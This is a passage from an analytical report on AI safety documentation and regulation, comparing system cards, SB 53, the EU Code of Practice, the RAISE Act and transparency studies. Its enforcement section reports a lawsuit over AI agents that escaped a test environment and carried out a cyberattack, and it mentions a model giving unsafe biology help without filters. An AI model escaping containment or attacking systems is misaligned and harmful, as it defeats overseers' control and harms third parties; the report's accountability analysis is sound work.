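It is also unclear whether the promise still applies. The companies intended it to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, so a company could argue that the newer laws have replaced it. That argument is weaker for bias and fairness, which California's law on frontier models doesn't cover.

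The second set of promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies that signed, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Zhipu, but not DeepSeek. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

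The companies also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, and to be open about how they carried out their frameworks. But they didn't promise a report for each release, and they could withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company could therefore keep its Seoul promises with a good framework and occasional updates, while publishing very little about a particular model.

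### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature noted that leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them provided "consistent and sufficient" reporting.

SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it. The total includes the original training run and all later training:

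$$C_{\text{original}} + C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n > 10^{26}$$

Here each $C$ is a number of basic arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with $9.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations and then uses another $10^{25}$ on a point release. The original is below the limit, but the point release, with a total of $1.05 \times 10^{26}$, is a frontier model. Outsiders usually can't check the sum, because companies such as OpenAI and Google rarely publish these figures. A small model below the limit could also be dangerous.

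The law has separate rules for frontier developers in general and for large ones, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts: website, a way to make contact, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | Yes | Yes |
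| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps under the safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
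| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The first two rows list the contents of what SB 53 calls a transparency report. A small frontier developer could comply with a model card that contains no safety results. A large one has to cover severe risks, but only in summary. A paragraph like the one in OpenAI's GPT-5.1 addendum, which gave conclusions without scores, might satisfy much of this requirement.

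SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping human control. The law therefore leaves much of a typical system card voluntary, including tests of how a chatbot responds to self-harm or treats users under 18.

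The developer can publish the required information in a system card, a model card or another larger document. It can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

SB 53 is much stricter about timing than the White House commitments. A developer must publish its report before or when it makes the model available to others. The law makes an exception for access by people who mainly help to develop or evaluate the model, but not for a public launch labelled "experimental" or "preview". If Google released a frontier model today the way it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a card three weeks later, the card would be too late. A developer can still publish a longer report afterwards, as Meta did for Muse Spark, if the required summaries are public on launch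 day.

The same deadline applies to a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". SB 53 doesn't define this phrase. A large developer sets its own test for when a change is substantial enough to require a new report, and must describe that test in its safety framework.

The company writes its own test, but it has to publish the test and can face a penalty for failing to follow it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can at least compare a release with the company's stated rule, which they couldn't do with the word "significant" in 2023. But a vague test carries less legal risk than a precise one, and the law does little to discourage vagueness.

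### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the voluntary code that they can use to show they are complying with it. The Safety and Security chapter of that code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has systemic risk. That threshold is a tenth of California's.

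Before putting such a model on the market, a developer that has signed the code must write a Safety and Security Model Report. It sends this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include several kinds of information that developers have left out of public documents:

| Missing from a public document | Required in the Model Report |
|---|---|
| What result would have changed Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2's biology tests | The foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risks would no longer hold |
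| The size of Google's safety margin for Gemini 3 Pro in cybersecurity | Details of the safety margins |
| How Google turned Gemini 3 Pro into Gemini 3.1 Pro | The training method, and how the model differs from the developer's others |
| Experts' judgments of Gemini 2.5's weapons-related answers, without the answers | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |

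The developer also has to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless it can't find any or the model qualifies for an exemption. The evaluators should have enough time, and the code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI could have relied on other testers to meet this standard.

The public gets much less than the AI Office. A developer must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information. The code could therefore lead to much better documentation without much changing what customers can read.

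The deadline is also flexible. The full report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer can take up to 15 business days longer under two conditions. It must give the AI Office an interim report with its reasons for going ahead, and the AI Office must consider it to be acting in good faith.

### The Model Documentation Form

The European Commission (2025) put the rules on more ordinary documentation in a separate Transparency chapter. These rules apply to general-purpose models whether or not the models pose systemic risks, though *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm AKD, notes an exemption for some open-source models.

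The chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which works like a detailed model card for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The law behind the form requires developers to document the model's number of parameters and energy consumption, both of which Google left out of the Gemini 3 Pro card. Companies that build on the model don't automatically get every detail. They can request more information if they explain why they need it, and the developer normally has 14 days to provide it, according to Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice*.

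Completing the form doesn't make the information public, so a developer can give regulators a full description of a model and still publish a short card with many gaps.

### When an EU report needs updating

The EU code covers point releases in more detail than SB 53. A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. This can be a material change in capability from further training, new tools, or more computation when the model answers. It can also be a serious incident or a better test method.

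If the developer deliberately makes such a change to the model, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the process applies before a new model is released and also "ahead of a significant update of an existing one".

The developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

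Developers don't have to repeat everything, because they can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. They get further exemptions for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each type of systemic risk, the developer has to show three things:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
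- It knows of no other difference, including in the safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

GPT-6 Luna shows why the last condition matters. It is less capable than GPT-6 Astra, so it might pass the benchmark test with Astra as the reference. But without product filters, Luna gave unsafe help on serious biology prompts far more often than Astra did. OpenAI would have to explain why this didn't make Luna riskier.

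A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluations, a public summary or the six-monthly update, but the developer must still justify the comparison in its Model Report. The reference model must either have completed a full assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The second option is a weakness, since an older model can serve as the reference without having had a Model Report, as long as there are no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

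The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. On that timetable, the Commission has had this power for only four months. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

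### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The final text of the New York law, in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a transparency report in almost the same words as California's law. It has the same computation and revenue thresholds and the same deadline, and it also lets developers use a system card or model card. The framework requirements differ slightly, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. This could make it harder to comply in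 New York with a vague rule about substantial modifications.

New York also raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. A new state office will be able to write further rules, so New York could require developers to publish more than California does without passing another law.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the final RAISE Act three months later. But SB 53 includes a clause under which it yields to any federal law that overrides it, so Congress could remove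 California's requirements.

A developer doesn't necessarily need a separate safety framework for each jurisdiction. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines material from the EU code and SB 53 in one document.

### One point release under each rule

Google's February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is a useful test case because it gives new conclusions about severe risks but no cybersecurity score. This table assumes that the model exceeds both computation limits and that Google follows the EU code.

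| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it force new severe-risk content? | Can Google refer to an older document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Voluntary, possibly superseded | Only if the release is "significant" and beyond the frontier | Yes, for anything that new evaluations don't cover |
| Seoul | Voluntary | No | Yes |
| SB 53 | In force | Yes, in summary, if the model is new or substantially modified | Yes, for supporting details |
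| EU code | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Yes, in full for the AI Office | Yes, for parts of the assessment that still apply |
| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 for later releases | Same as SB 53 |

If Google's test for a substantial modification resembled its current framework's rule for new assessments, SB 53 would probably require new content, because performance had improved and Gemini 3 Pro had already met the alert threshold for hacking. Google's published statement that the new model was better at hacking but still below the critical level would probably count as a summary of the result. SB 53 doesn't explicitly require a score, so the card could still lack one, which is its most important gap.

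The EU code would require much more. Gemini 3.1 Pro's higher scores make it hard to treat the model as similarly safe to Gemini 3 Pro, especially for risks from automated AI research. Google would have to give the AI Office all the relevant results, including the missing hacking score, though it could leave that score out of the public summary.

A high-compute mode would be a harder case under SB 53. The law's computation threshold covers only training, and a developer could argue that a mode like GPT-5.4 Pro doesn't modify the model. That argument alone wouldn't be enough under the EU code, which lists an increase in the computation used to answer as a possible reason for an update. If the increase materially changed the model's capabilities and undermined the earlier justification for accepting its risks, the developer would need a new assessment even if the trained model stayed the same.

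### Complaints and enforcement

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI might have violated SB 53 with its Astra releases. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group said the company hadn't done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The Astra card contains a lot of evidence about alignment, but whether this is enough depends on what OpenAI promised in its framework. Test results can show how often a model misbehaves without showing whether that misbehaviour could lead to a catastrophe. If OpenAI promised to assess whether it could, a long alignment section might not satisfy the promise. Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53, so the Midas Project can't take the question to court itself.

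California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack in mid-November 2026, and his office announced the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment. The state alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escapes.

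The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those laws may suit the case better, because SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information, report incidents and follow their own frameworks. It sets no general standard for how securely they must run experiments.

The case still matters for safety documents because the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public with assurances that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI had discussed the incident in the Astra card in September. If the court accepts the state's argument, a developer could be liable for a misleading assurance about safety even if it had published every document that SB 53 requires.

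## Studies comparing the safety content of these documents

Developers can publish much more than the law requires. To see what they disclose in practice, several research groups have checked documents against a fixed list of subjects. The groups found large differences between developers, but none set out to measure the effect of document type.

### Model cards differ from one another

Two studies examined model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share downloadable models. Both samples contain only model cards, so document type cannot explain the differences among the documents.

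In December 2025, *AI Transparency Atlas* reviewed 100 cards and rated their coverage of 11 subjects as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and benchmark scores. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about using the model. Google's fixed headings are therefore unusual. The sample is small for such a large site, and an earlier study that the paper cites covered 32,000 cards.

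In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026. They searched the models' cards for words related to a list of AI risks from NIST, the US standards agency. Of the 500 models, 498 had a card and 376 had fields specifically about safety.

The number of safety words depended mostly on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google contained many, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation ($R^2 < 0.01$), so developers don't seem to write more about safety when more people use a model. The study includes only popular models, so it can't show whether obscure ones have worse cards.

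The 500 cards also reflect fewer than 500 separate decisions, because developers often reuse text across several sizes of one model, and Qwen alone accounts for 96 of the models. The cards from one developer therefore look alike even if nobody there has thought much about safety documentation.

The researchers found acceptable use policies, which list forbidden uses, for only 106 models (21.2%), but this figure depends heavily on where they looked. Alibaba has such a policy for Qwen, which they didn't count because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Counting it would have raised the figure to about 40%. Leaving it out was reasonable because the study was about what readers can learn from the cards, but a study of whether developers have policies would need to include it.

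### Why company scores disagree

*AI Transparency Atlas* also scored 50 models automatically. For each topic, a program searched the web for public information, and three language models voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. The scoring cost less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most developers scored below 60%.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave xAI 14 points out of 100, tying it with the image company Midjourney for last place. Both results could be accurate, because the two studies measure different things. Safety evaluation and critical risks make up 45% of the Atlas's weighting. Only ten of the index's 100 indicators concern risks and measures to reduce them, while 34 concern the data, computation and other resources used to build the model. xAI's Grok 4 card, with its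 many safety scores, would do much better under the Atlas's weights.

The Atlas has several other weaknesses. It scores developers rather than individual models. It describes a framework with 23 subsections, but its table lists 36. It also doesn't compare the language models' votes with human judgments.

Its figures for the most neglected subjects also need some care, because the sample includes vision models, and a test for deception may make little sense for some of them. Each subject was worth four points per model, or 200 points across the 50 models. The models lost 148 points (74%) on deception, 124 (62%) on hallucinations (false statements) and 116 (58%) on child safety.

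The Transparency Index is a more careful study, in which people reviewed all the evidence. It covers 13 companies, which scored 40.69 on average. IBM came first with 95. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues found that companies often published results on capabilities and risks, but gave too little detail for others to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

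The average had been 58 in 2024, but the 2025 edition added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek and used new indicators. Stanford HAI, the university institute that published a summary of the index, notes that this was the first time the indicators had changed. Every company listed with scores in both years went down, from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, which suggests that the new companies don't fully explain the lower average, although harder questions might.

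The index also measures more than the documents published with a model. It asked companies to submit reports about their practices, and researchers gathered the information for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators as part of the process. These disclosures benefit the public, but they mean that a high score can reflect a company's cooperation with researchers as well as the quality of its system cards.

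The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader still. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in July 2026, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. The grades follow the American university scale, from A (4.0) to F (0).

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
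| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The last column is the most relevant to safety documents, because it covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside testers. Google DeepMind, which relies on short cards and separate reports, got the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish long system cards. This suggests that a developer doesn't need to publish long system cards to get a good grade.

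The overall grades are harder to use for this purpose because they also cover subjects such as military contracts, whistleblower protection and support for an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Each expert also chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

The five companies that answered the institute's survey also took the top five places in the ranking. Answering is one of the indicators, and it gives the experts more evidence that could raise a company's score. But companies that take safety more seriously may also be more willing to answer, so the pattern doesn't show that the survey distorted the ranking.

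### Length compared with detail

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a narrower comparison of the documents themselves. It counted pages for seven developers' models and rated how much detail they gave about several kinds of dangerous capability. It found no model card for xAI's Grok 3. The page counts for the other six were:

| Document | Type | All pages | Ordinary safety tests | Severe-risk tests |
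|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | System card | 122 | 10.5 | 36 |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | System card | 31.5 | 7 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model card | 17 | 2 | 8 |
| Llama 4 | Model card | 14.5 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Technical report | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-4 | Technical report | 12.5 | 1 | 0 |

The Claude 4 card had the most pages on severe risks, but they made up about 30% of the document, compared with 51% for o3 and 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of the rest was a 29-page alignment assessment, which the institute called the first comprehensive one in the industry. The o3 card had five pages on outside evaluations, while the Claude 4 card had two.

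Page counts are hard to compare because the Claude 4 and o3 documents each cover two models and the Llama 4 figure comes from printing a web page. More importantly, the institute's own ratings show that a longer section can be less detailed. The institute rated the Gemini 2.5 Pro card's coverage of hacking as highly detailed and the o3 card's as moderately detailed, although the o3 section ran from page 15 to 22 and the Gemini section only from page 11 to 13. Google had published its hacking tests in separate papers, which don't add to the card's page count.

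A better measure of detail is whether readers get the information they need to interpret each test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed 28 criteria for this after consulting 23 experts. The criteria cover exam-style tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge. They include whether the developer reports the number of questions, the exact version tested, the safeguards that were on, and a human score for comparison. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, a developer can show it to an independent organization that vouches for it. The criteria apply only to the reporting, so a poor test could meet all of them if the developer described it well enough.

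*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the documents for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because some criteria are alternatives to each other, the overall comparison counted 23. Eight were fully met by at least one document, eight were partly met at best, and seven were not met by any. None of the documents gave an example question, fully described how the developer had tried to get the best performance out of the model, or stated what result would have changed the conclusion.

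| Document | Pages with chemical and biological tests | Most criteria at least partly met for one test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 88 to 103 | 11 of 23 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12 to 15 | 11 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 to 11 | 5 of 19 |

The Claude 4 section was several times longer than the o3 section, but its best-reported test met no more criteria than the best-reported o3 test. Anthropic used the extra space mainly to report more tests. The o3 and Gemini sections were closer in length, yet the best-reported o3 test met more than twice as many criteria as the best-reported Gemini test.

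The missing details can change how readers interpret a score. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. The test's makers later found that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% on a harder version.

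Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, then all three authors settled disagreements and sent their findings to the companies. This is a stronger method than counting pages, though the same three people had helped write the standard. They also chose documents that were among the most detailed of spring 2025, so their results don't describe the industry as a whole or the cards of late 2026. Overall, they had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

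Keyword counts are even weaker evidence of detail than page counts. In the study of 500 open models, 256 cards contained at least one word related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it is very unlikely that half of the most downloaded models were tested for weapons risks. Chae and colleagues themselves complain that many safety sections contain only general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content.

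The presence of a word in a document can also suggest more testing than the developer did. In a later comparison of eight developers, from November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that Anthropic's tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 concentrated on biology and didn't cover chemical risk, which a search for "chemical" in the model's card couldn't have established.

### Five documents side by side

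The table below compares five documents from earlier sections on the same list of questions. "Partly" means a document covers only some subjects, gives changes without rates, or relies on an older document for much of the information. A safeguard test is any measurement of how well a protection works, and protections include refusal training. Stated limits can concern the model or the evidence.

| Document | Threshold verdicts | Severe-risk scores | Comparison baselines | Outside testing | Safeguard tests | Stated limits |
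|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 addendum | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Gemini 3 Pro card | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro framework report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro card | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |

All five documents report whether the model reached the developer's thresholds. They differ much more in the evidence they give for those conclusions. The three shorter documents include no outside testing, and none gives a full set of severe-risk scores.

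The table is cruder than STREAM, because a single well-reported test gets the same "yes" as a whole chapter. It also makes Google's documents look less complete than they are in combination. Together, the card and the framework report for Gemini 3 Pro would have a "yes" in every column except safeguard tests.

### What document type is tangled with

The GPT-5.1 addendum contains less safety evidence than the GPT-6 Astra system card, but the table can't show that document type is the reason, because the two differ in other ways. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, while GPT-5.1 was below High. OpenAI also published the Astra card almost ten months later, after California's SB 53 had taken effect. Any of these differences could have led OpenAI to publish more about Astra.

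If the effects simply add up, the difference in content between two documents is

$$\Delta_{\text{content}} = \Delta_{\text{type}} + \Delta_{\text{developer}} + \Delta_{\text{capability}} + \Delta_{\text{date}} + \Delta_{\text{law}}$$

Researchers can observe the left side, but they want to know the first term on the right. They can find it only if the other four terms are zero or can be estimated well. The real relationship is probably more complicated, since a law could affect short documents more than ones that already exceed its requirements.

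The page-count comparison from July 2025 has this problem in an extreme form. It includes one document per developer, so DeepSeek and Zhipu are represented only by technical reports, and Anthropic and OpenAI only by system cards. The system cards contain far more about severe risks. The document type could explain this difference, or Anthropic and OpenAI might have written more about severe risks under any title. Adding more pages or keywords to the count wouldn't separate the two explanations.

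Differences in the tests also make it harder to compare developers. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, turned the documents for recent models into trading cards to make them easier to compare. They found that developers often test different things, and that even when two report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings.

### Comparisons within one developer

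Comparing documents from the same developer removes some of these differences, because the staff, policies and tests behind them are much the same. The two Gemini 3 Pro documents come closest to a fair comparison, since they also cover the same model and date from the same period. The difference in their coverage of outside testing therefore comes from how Google divided its material between the model card and the longer report. It doesn't show what Google would have put in the card if it hadn't planned the report.

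OpenAI's appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out 19 days after the Astra card, under the same laws, and repeated much of the same testing. Adding to an older card therefore does not always lead to thin evidence. The lack of severe-risk scores for GPT-5.1 must have had at least one other cause, such as the date, the law or OpenAI's view of how much the model had changed.

Comparisons over a longer period are less reliable. Workroom Productions (2026), a software tester's website, points out that Anthropic's documentation grew from six pages of assessment for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 to more than 200 pages for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But this compares an addendum with a full system card for a far more capable model.

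Even a comparison between documents from the same month can mislead, because the developer chooses the document type after looking at the release. If a developer writes addenda for small changes, its addenda will contain less than its full cards even if the format has no effect. Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when doctors give a stronger drug to sicker patients, because the drug can appear to make people worse.

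### How to isolate the effect

A good observational study would start with releases rather than documents. For each release, researchers would save everything the developer had published by launch day. They would record whether each piece of information was new, inherited or missing, so that a link to an old card wasn't counted as a new test or as missing information. Two people would independently score each document, with the title and the developer's name removed, using criteria like STREAM's for every kind of severe risk.

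The researchers would then look for pairs of releases, each from the same developer, that were close in date and capability and subject to the same laws but had different types of document. They would need many pairs from several developers, because the documents in a single pair could differ by chance. OpenAI's addenda and updates from October 2026 would provide some of the material.

This study still couldn't distinguish a test that the developer didn't run from one that it didn't publish. The EU's AI Office is in a better position, because it receives full Model Reports. For each release, it could calculate

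$$\text{share disclosed} = \frac{\text{results published}}{\text{results in the Model Report}}$$

Suppose one developer runs 40 tests and publishes 10 results, while another runs 10 tests and publishes all of them. Someone counting published results would treat the two as equal, but the first has disclosed 25% of its results and the second 100%. The AI Office could publish these shares for each type of document without revealing the confidential results.

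An experiment would give clearer evidence. A developer could give the same test results to two teams of writers and ask one for a model card and the other for a system card. A consistent difference between the documents over many releases would show how the format affects what writers include. This experiment wouldn't show whether developers run fewer tests when they plan to write a short card. To measure that, the developer would have to choose the type of document at random before testing began, while still meeting its legal duties and running every test needed to decide whether the release was safe.
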